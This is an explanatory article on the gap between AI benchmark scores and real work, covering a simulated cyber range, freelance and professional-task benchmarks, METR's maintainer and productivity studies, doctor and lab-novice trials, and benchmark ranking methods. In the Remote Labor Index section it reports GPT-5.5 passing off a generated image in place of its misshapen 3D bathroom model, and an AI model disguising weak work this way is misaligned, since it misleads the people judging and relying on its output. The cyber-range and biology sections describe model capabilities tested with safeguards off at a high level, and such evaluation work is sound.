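When a benchmark simulates a whole environment, the test conditions can be hard to see from the score. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range* (a simulated computer network for testing attacks). The institute had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

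Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for its offices, system administrators and researchers. A model had to obtain the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research network. It started with the objective and a computer with common hacking tools, but no login details. The builders hadn't planted a route for it to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools.

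Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Chance can't explain these results, but all the runs attacked the same network, Zero Energy. The 12 successes are therefore strong evidence about that network and much weaker evidence about networks with a different design.

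The range had automatic protection on its computers, which earlier ranges lacked, but no security team to notice 15 hours of experiments on the company's servers, disconnect a machine or change a password. The score therefore measures whether the models can find a way through, and gives almost no information about whether they could do it unnoticed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the same point in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, adds there that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The missing team matters more for some targets than others. A bank may have people watching its network all night, but a small manufacturer may have nobody, so this part of the simulation is realistic for that firm.

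The models also started with more access than UK AISI intended. An error in a router's settings let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The result is therefore no evidence that the models could have got in from outside. UK AISI calls this situation "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already inside. The starting point is plausible, since real attackers do get that far by other means, such as tricking an employee. But a headline saying that the models "broke in" leaves out that they began partly inside. The next version of the range will test both starting points separately.

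Several other conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, one of Windows' protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

Real networks can also be easier to attack than Zero Energy, which was small and tidy, lacked the forgotten old machines that many companies have, and had no staff for an attacker to deceive. Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many real networks. The institute regards the result as a minimum, because a bigger budget, a better scaffold or a human guide might achieve more. In earlier work, UK AISI found that raising the compute limit changed how capable agents appeared.

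A fair reading is that these models can get from a foothold inside a well-configured network to one of its most protected parts without help, for a few hundred dollars, if nobody is monitoring the network. That is alarming enough to justify the NCSC's advice to find and fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. But the result isn't a success rate for attacks on real companies, where defenders can respond and may have AI models of their own. The British government, for example, is exploring their use in its own cyber defence, as it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

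### Tests closer to real work

Some benchmark builders have tried to close these gaps by putting more of the real conditions into the test. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, gives models assignments from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the assignments, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as state of the art in professional work, but ranking above other models doesn't show how often its work would be good enough.

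GDPval gives the model a full brief and the materials for each assignment, and the model submits its work once. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to come with greater usefulness in practice, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Part of an accountant's job is to find out what the client needs and which records are missing, which a model given a complete brief doesn't have to do.

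The Remote Labor Index (Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 of them, including 3D models, architectural plans and animated advertisements. Half took the original freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met this standard in 2.5% of projects.

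Two tests of economically valuable work, published weeks apart, gave the best AI scores of just under 50% and 2.5% against the professional standard. The lower score came from the Remote Labor Index, whose projects are longer and involve many more kinds of files, including video and 3D designs, which agents at the time handled badly. The gap is another example of how much a score depends on the mix of tasks.

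By July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about ±4.6 points. Some of the rise since 2025 comes from a better setup. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150 and worked with a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The criticism improved the results, so feedback from a real client might help too.

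The projects exclude physical work, work that requires talking with the client, and work whose success can only be judged over time, such as improving a website's search ranking. The pass mark also doesn't count partial usefulness. A floor plan that fails because of two wrong dimensions scores the same as an empty file, though an architect could correct the plan and save hours.

The Center for AI Safety also tested how much automatic grading would change the result. It built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and compares them, and adjusted it until it agreed with the human pass rate for four earlier agents. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

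| Model | Passed by human reviewers | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and deliver a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges still have trouble operating 3D software. The AI judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, so it could be useful for comparing them.

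Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks even closer to its own daily work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, for which the model must gather some of the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria, which is different from finishing 65% of the tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers six models, including the two in its title, and none reached the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks come from one small research organisation, so another employer would have to build its own version of the test to learn much about how well models do its work.

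### Simulated users

In tests of customer service agents, a second language model usually plays the customer. *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test from Amazon's cloud division. The simulated user gets a description of a person and their goals, such as a 36-year-old from Denver who needs a return flight, a hotel room and an estimate of the week's cost, on a budget of $2,500. It first asks for the flight, then uses the description to answer the agent's questions. Another model imitates the booking system, and a third checks a list of statements that must be true at the end, such as that the agent searched for flights before booking one.

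Tasks are harder when a model has to converse with the user. In 2025, Salesforce reported that agents' success rate on its business tasks dropped to about 35% when they had to ask the user follow-up questions. Newer models do better on other tests of this kind, such as Thinkingbox, where Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5%.

A simulated customer is still easier to deal with than many real ones. The Denver traveller knows what he wants, and his answers have to agree with the description. Real customers give the wrong date, change their minds halfway through or try to talk the agent into a refund they aren't entitled to. A builder can add such behaviour to the description, but only after thinking of it. Amazon's test also uses a simulated booking system, so it can't measure how an agent would handle a real one that times out or charges a card twice.

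### Where the "37% gap" comes from

Companies that sell AI services often quote a figure of 37% for how much worse AI agents do in deployment than in the laboratory. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* attributes the figure to research based on production data from Amazon and other businesses, while Prefactor's *From Lab to Liability* credits it to a 2026 analysis by Kili Technology.

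The number goes back to *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), which proposes judging business agents by cost, speed, security and consistency as well as accuracy. Mehta tested six agents on 300 tasks written for the study, and ran 60 of the tasks ten times to measure consistency. None of this took place in a working business, so the study couldn't have measured a gap between laboratory and deployment. Its measure of "production success" was how ready the agents seemed to 15 experts. The consistency results also need caution, because they show one agent succeeding eight times in a row more often (72.8%) than in a single attempt (70.3%), which is impossible on the same tasks.

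Mehta cites the Amazon paper by Shu and colleagues for the 37%, and doesn't present it as a result of these tests. That paper compares a team of cooperating agents with a single agent that has all the team's tools, on 30 simulated scenarios in each of three fields, so it has no deployment data either. In software development, the team succeeded in 90% of scenarios and the single agent in 53%, a difference of 37 percentage points. This was the largest of the three differences, and Shu and colleagues correctly describe it as a drop of "up to 37%" from using one agent instead of several. The drop was 30 points in travel planning and 10 in mortgage applications.

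## What happened when benchmarked systems were measured in real work?

Studies in programming, medicine and laboratory biology have measured AI systems in real work, or in conditions much closer to it than a benchmark's. Each study changes different test conditions.

### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

On SWE-bench, a patch succeeds if it passes the tests. In the projects the tasks come from, it would also have to satisfy a *maintainer*, one of the programmers who look after a project and decide which changes to merge into its official code. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers judged patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The tasks and patches stayed the same, so any difference between the maintainers' decisions and the test results comes from how the patches were graded.

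Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them who had written which patch. METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. Reviewers differ in taste, and the setup lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a new patch. METR therefore treated 68% as the result that good patches could expect from these reviewers, and divided the models' results by it:

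*adjusted acceptance = share of tasks with an accepted patch ÷ 0.68*

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the model's adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the automated scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected more than four in ten of the patches that passed the tests.

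The 68% comes from 47 patches, so it could be off by about 13 points either way, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

Some of the rejected patches were faulty only in ignoring the project's coding standards. Others broke other code or didn't fix the reported bug, even though they had passed the tests. METR also counted the patches that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this threshold, but the models' scores were again roughly half of their automated ones, so maintainers' objections to minor flaws can't explain the gap.

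METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints. METR doesn't dispute that benchmarks are useful for comparing models. METR's sample covers 3 of SWE-bench's 12 projects and one scaffold.

Acceptance by maintainers also seemed to improve more slowly than the automated scores, by 9.6 points a year. This finding is much weaker, since it rests on five models and isn't significant at the usual 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, which didn't hold the record when it came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the trend was reversed.

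### Do the tests reject good patches too?

For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. Maintainers checked this by reviewing 31 failing patches for 27 of the tasks and found a valid patch for only one task (3.7%). This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, in which 35.5% of 138 hard tasks had tests that reject some correct fixes.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the samples, since OpenAI audited only hard tasks. METR's 27 tasks, which came from a pilot and a later check, weren't a random sample either. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

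OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a working fix, while METR asked whether maintainers would accept the patch an agent had actually written. Suppose 35.5% of METR's 27 tasks had tests that could reject a working fix, half the patches for those tasks worked, and maintainers accepted the working patches at about 39%, the same rate as AI patches that passed the tests. METR should then have found about two patches that maintainers would accept but the tests had rejected. It found one, so the two results are compatible.

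If the true rate were 19%, the 24-point gap would shrink to about 12 points. The disagreement could therefore account for about half of the gap METR found, but not all of it.

All five models are old by now. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test in which six models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, tried to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of their ideas could in principle go into the project. This isn't directly comparable with the 23%, because "could in principle" is a lower bar than merging a finished patch. The gains were also small, about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

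### Does an AI assistant save time?

A benchmark leaves the model alone with a task description. At work, a programmer has to decide what to hand over, explain it, check the result and perhaps repair it. METR's first productivity trial measured the combined effect of all this on how long the work takes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had known for years. They listed the tasks beforehand, and chance decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*

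The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

At the time, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. A simple calculation shows how such a model can still slow an expert down. If the programmer has to do the task by hand whenever the AI's attempt fails, AI saves time only if

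*time spent prompting and checking < success rate × time to do the task by hand*

If AI succeeds at a one-hour task 50% of the time, the programmer can spend up to 30 minutes on prompting and checking before AI stops saving time. At 23%, the average in the maintainer review before adjustment, the limit is about 14 minutes. These limits are a bit low, since a failed attempt can still contain something useful. But people who know a project well work quickly by hand, which lowers the limit further.

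The trial shows how the tools affected these developers' time, but it can't separate the time lost to the model's mistakes from the time lost to explaining and waiting. The developers were also unusually expert in their own projects, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools would affect a beginner or someone working in unfamiliar code.

### The experiment that developers didn't want to join

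METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup.

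METR doesn't trust these figures because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

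Holding back a single task can change the result a lot. A developer might have eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to 2 hours. AI cuts the total from 60 hours to 40, a saving of a third. If the developer doesn't submit the long task, the experiment measures a saving of only 5%. METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the true speedup, and that AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

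METR has since tried cheaper methods. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. By this estimate, AI made the staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people use AI where they expect it to work and for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. They also spend part of the day on other work. Someone who is four times as fast for half of an eight-hour day does 20 hours' worth of work, which makes them 2.5 times as productive overall.

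The person with the highest figure usually had more than two agents running at once. Developers in METR's trials worked on one task at a time, so the trials may have missed a large part of the benefit to people who run several agents at once.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged even the direction of the effect. Self-reports are therefore weak evidence for the size of a gain, though the tools have improved enough since that trial to make a real gain quite plausible.

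### How much of the extra code reaches users?

Companies have far more data than any trial. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company introduced the coding agents Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted them merged about 24% more *pull requests* (proposed code changes) than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study. Most of them already had older AI tools, so the 24% is in addition to any gains from those tools.

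However, the agents were not assigned at random. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the researchers estimated what adopters would have done without the agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also point out that counting merged pull requests is not the same as measuring the value they deliver.

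Randomised experiments with an older kind of assistant, which suggests how to complete a piece of code, found a similar gain. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports on three of them, covering 4,867 developers at work. Those with access to the assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The three results differed, and each was uncertain on its own. Experience may explain much of the contrast with METR's first trial, because METR had picked people who knew their projects extremely well.

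The size of the gain also depends on where in the process someone measures it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Code-completion tools raised the number of *commits* (saved changes to the code) by 40%, interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. For agents that work alongside the developer, IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* gives the other measures from the same study:

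| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Software releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where they found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Their estimate for how easily AI can replace human effort, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25, which is low. In a standard economic model with that elasticity, and with coding and all the other human work counting equally,

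*output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × other work⁻³)^(−⅓)*

where 1 is the level before AI. If coding rises to 2.4 (an increase of 140%) and the other work stays at 1, output rises by 23%. With unlimited coding, it would still rise by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but the model shows how an enormous gain on the part of the job that benchmarks test can lead to a modest gain overall.

Review seems to be one of the bottlenecks. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies. After introducing AI agents, the companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but their rate of completing planned tasks and features didn't change significantly. Pull requests took 49% longer to merge, and the share that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. This fits METR's maintainer review, where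 many patches that passed the tests still weren't good enough to merge.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses similar economic reasoning to reach a more optimistic estimate for Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that, if each line is as good as before, coding agents alone must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is doubtful, given what happened to reviews at the 700 companies.

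### Doctors who get advice from a model

In medicine, researchers have compared a model working alone with a doctor who can consult it. The doctor has to ask the model for advice and then decide whether to follow it, so the comparison isolates how those steps affect the final decision.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several such trials. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 didn't reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In Goh and colleagues' second trial, on treating and managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they weren't clearly better than GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with AI again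 weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

A model's benchmark score can therefore be accurate and still overstate what its users will achieve. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) explains why in more detail. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 cases without help and then answered the same cases with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the gain might come from thinking about each case twice.

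When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the bad advice 64.6% of the time and gave in the other 35.4%. With these rates,

*change in accuracy = 0.643 × (share of cases where only the model is right) − 0.354 × (share where only the physician is right)*

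The model helps as long as cases where only the model is right are at least 55% as common as cases where only the physician is right. Even a model somewhat less accurate than the physician could help on average, because physicians accept good advice more often than bad advice.

When physicians thought a cited source supported the model's answer, their adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already inclined to believe an answer may also have been readier to call its source supportive. Still, a benchmark that counts only correct answers would not measure this effect, and two models with the same accuracy could do quite different amounts of harm if one presents its mistakes more convincingly.

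These studies scored doctors' answers. None of the results shows what would have happened to patients, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which has worried governments and AI developers because it suggests that a model might help a beginner acquire dangerous skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

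For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day working on five tasks without a teacher. The tasks included growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA, and together they resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to work out which materials and equipment they needed. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Hong and colleagues chose them for their results on three biology benchmarks. The filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off.

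Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main measure. On cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. People with models succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

The group with models also got further in general. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of that group completed 21 of them. A statistical model pooling all the tasks estimates that access to AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). So the trial is weak evidence for a modest benefit and fairly good evidence against a very large one, at least for these models and beginners.

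It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the core tasks, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The work was far harder for beginners than anyone expected. When only one person in 15 succeeds without AI, even a doubling is hard to detect. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 6% success rate from a 12% one.

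Biology benchmarks use technical questions from experts, which may explain why high scores led to so little. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first order sooner than those without, but they were no more likely to order the right things.

Some skills are also hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten people with access to models never uploaded a picture, so they may not have used all of the models' abilities. However, those who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

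The benchmarks may account for part of the gap between high scores and useful help. *LABBench2* (2026) made an existing set of biology questions more realistic, for instance by having models write an answer instead of choosing one, or find the information they need first. Scores fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. The test involved no beginners or laboratory work, so some of the gap can appear before anyone tries to use a model's help in the lab.

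### Which condition made the difference?

Some of these studies can attribute a gap to one condition more precisely than others. The table lists the main study or trial from each field.

| Study | What changed from a typical benchmark | What the study can't separate | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's maintainer review | A maintainer judges the finished patch | Lack of ability from lack of instructions and feedback | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 |
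| METR's first productivity trial | An expert uses the model on familiar work | The model's mistakes from the time spent on prompting and checking | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Goh's diagnostic trial | A doctor decides what to ask and believe | Poor questions from distrust of good answers | GPT-4 |
| Hong and colleagues' trial | A beginner asks the questions and does physical work | Poor questions from lack of manual skill | Mid-2025 models from three companies |

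The maintainer review gives the clearest answer because two graders judged the same patches. It is also the least like real work, since nobody could ask the agent for a revision. The laboratory trial was much closer to real conditions, but it differed from the benchmarks in who the users were, how long the work took and whether it was physical. Finding out which difference mattered most would require giving experienced biologists the same models and tasks, or having beginners answer written questions with a model's help.

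The results also can't be combined into a general discount for benchmark scores, because they measure different things. METR found a 24-point gap between two graders, another result was a 19% increase in working time, and the laboratory trial measured how many people succeeded. There is no reason to expect that subtracting 24 points from a model's law exam score, for example, would give a better estimate of its legal work.

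### Field studies have errors too

Results from real work can be more useful than benchmark scores but much less precise. The interval in METR's first productivity trial is 37 points wide, while the 95% interval around a typical score on SWE-bench Verified is about 7 points wide. More participants would narrow the trial's interval, but METR was already paying its developers $150 an hour, and the control group becomes more expensive as AI improves, because tasks take longer without AI.

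Control groups also become harder to find. By March 2026, 95% of the companies in the Harvard study had introduced coding agents. The other 5% are probably unusual in other ways, so comparing them with the adopters could be misleading. METR's second experiment had the same problem with individual developers.

Studies of existing data avoid the cost and the reluctant participants, but they are limited to what a company records. Pull requests are easy to count, but an agent can produce more of them by splitting its work into smaller pieces, without getting more done. Construct validity is therefore as much of a problem here as in benchmarks. The Microsoft study measured merged pull requests, while the Harvard study also counted completed tasks, which may be why only the Microsoft study reads like a success story.

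Field studies are also slow. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the results were published in February 2026. GPT-5 was released more than halfway through the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 was released in its last week. Every model in the trial is now more than a year old. Researchers can run a benchmark on a new model within days of its release, so evidence about real work will nearly always cover older models than the scores in an announcement do.

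An old negative result still helps explain why a high score didn't translate into useful work. For example, beginners will still have trouble recognising wrong answers from better models, though they will see fewer of them. But the 19% slowdown is no longer a reasonable estimate for current tools, and citing it against a model from late 2026 is a bigger mistake than taking that model's SWE-bench score at face value.

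### A result that beat expectations

These studies mostly found smaller gains than people had expected from the models' scores. A score of 80% doesn't predict any particular saving of time or money, so researchers can only compare the results with people's forecasts. This makes it harder to tell when models do better in real work than their scores suggested.

The best example comes from AI research. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published its report in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, and ruled out faster growth in computing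 power as the cause.

The speedup was greater than many informed people had expected. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the speedup from AI alone would be about 1.8 times.

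In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because the employees had put little effort into their answers. The software studies also found that individual speed is different from the progress of a whole company. But a company that doubles its rate of progress has gained far more than the 20% increase in software releases on GitHub, perhaps because its researchers know the models unusually well and can use them before anyone else.

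This is only partly a field result, though. METR measured the acceleration with an index of benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, so the result has the same weaknesses as those benchmarks. METR acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the public version of the report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

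## Can scores rank models and track progress even when they mislead about level?

METR used benchmark scores to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, although its own maintainer review had found that such scores can greatly overstate how much of an agent's work is usable. That finding doesn't rule out this use, just as a clock being ten minutes fast doesn't stop it from showing which of two trains left first or how long each journey took. The strongest case for benchmarks is that they rank models and track progress correctly even though they often misstate a model's level.

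### Rankings that carried over

The best evidence comes from image recognition. Hardt presents it in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems introducing the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. ImageNet is much harder and includes spaniel breeds that most people would confuse. When researchers compared popular models on both, the rankings largely agreed. The ImageNet ranking also carried over well to many other datasets.

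Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, using noisy material from the web. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. If one set of photographs is blurrier than another, three models might drop from 90%, 80% and 70% to 78%, 67% and 55%. Anyone who quoted the first figures as the models' accuracy on photographs would be wrong about all three, but the models would still rank in the same order. Hardt therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks.

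The agreement is also some evidence that reusing a test doesn't ruin it. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, so researchers had many chances to fit their models to its pictures. If they did, the fitting can't have helped some models much more than others.

### What language models changed

In the ImageNot experiment, every design learned from the same data. But language models learn from different collections of text, and outsiders usually don't know what is in them. One model may outrank a better one because it has seen far more material resembling the test.

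Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the test's subject before comparing them. Suppose model A scores 70% on a law test and model B scores 75%. After both train on the same practice questions, A scores 84% and B 78%. B's original lead came from preparation, and A is better at learning this kind of law. But outsiders can't retrain every commercial model. Someone using the models as sold may also still be better off with B, if its preparation helps with their cases too.

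Language models also take many different tests, so ranking them overall means combining the results. Hardt compares this to an election in which each benchmark votes by ranking the models. According to voting theory, no way of combining rankings is perfect, and a small example shows one of the problems. Suppose five benchmarks each rank models A and B, and the model whose places add up to the lowest total wins. A weak model, C, is then added to the rankings.

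| | Benchmarks 1 to 3 | Benchmarks 4 and 5 | Sum of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C joins | 1st | 2nd | 7 |
| B, before C joins | 2nd | 1st | 8 |
| A, after C joins | 1st | 3rd | 9 |
| B, after C joins | 2nd | 1st | 8 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 13 |

B overtakes A, although neither has answered any new questions. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top models in this way, and that the problem gets worse as the tasks become more diverse. Averaging the percentages avoids this problem, but then a benchmark with widely spread scores has more influence on the ranking than one on which every model scores between 90% and 95%.

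It can also be hard to find graders for the strongest models. Testers often use a language model as judge, but such judges favour their own answers. A few human verdicts can correct for this bias. But when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would.

### Placing models on one scale

Exam boards face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. One solution is *item response theory*, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe as a set of techniques for estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form,

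*log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty*

where *p* is the probability of success and log is the natural logarithm. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 50%, and model C has taken only a hard one and scored 73%. These scores can't be compared directly, but model B has taken both benchmarks and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, A's ability is 0 and B's is 2, because 88% corresponds to odds of about 2.7². B's 27% puts it one unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. C's 73% puts it one unit above that, at 4.

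| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 5% (predicted) |
| B | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| C | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 73% |

A and C are now on one scale even though they never took the same test. The calculation also predicts the two missing scores, so a tester can check it by running those two tests. If C scored 80% on the easy benchmark, one number per model would not be enough to describe the three models.

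### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method of this kind to join whole benchmarks, because most of them saturate too quickly to show long-run trends. Models tested on several benchmarks link them, as B does in the example. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI currently fits to 59 benchmarks and reports for 264 models released since 2023.

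The benchmarks range from grade-school maths and chess puzzles to the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. Before combining them, Epoch AI adjusts each score for guessing and for known faults:

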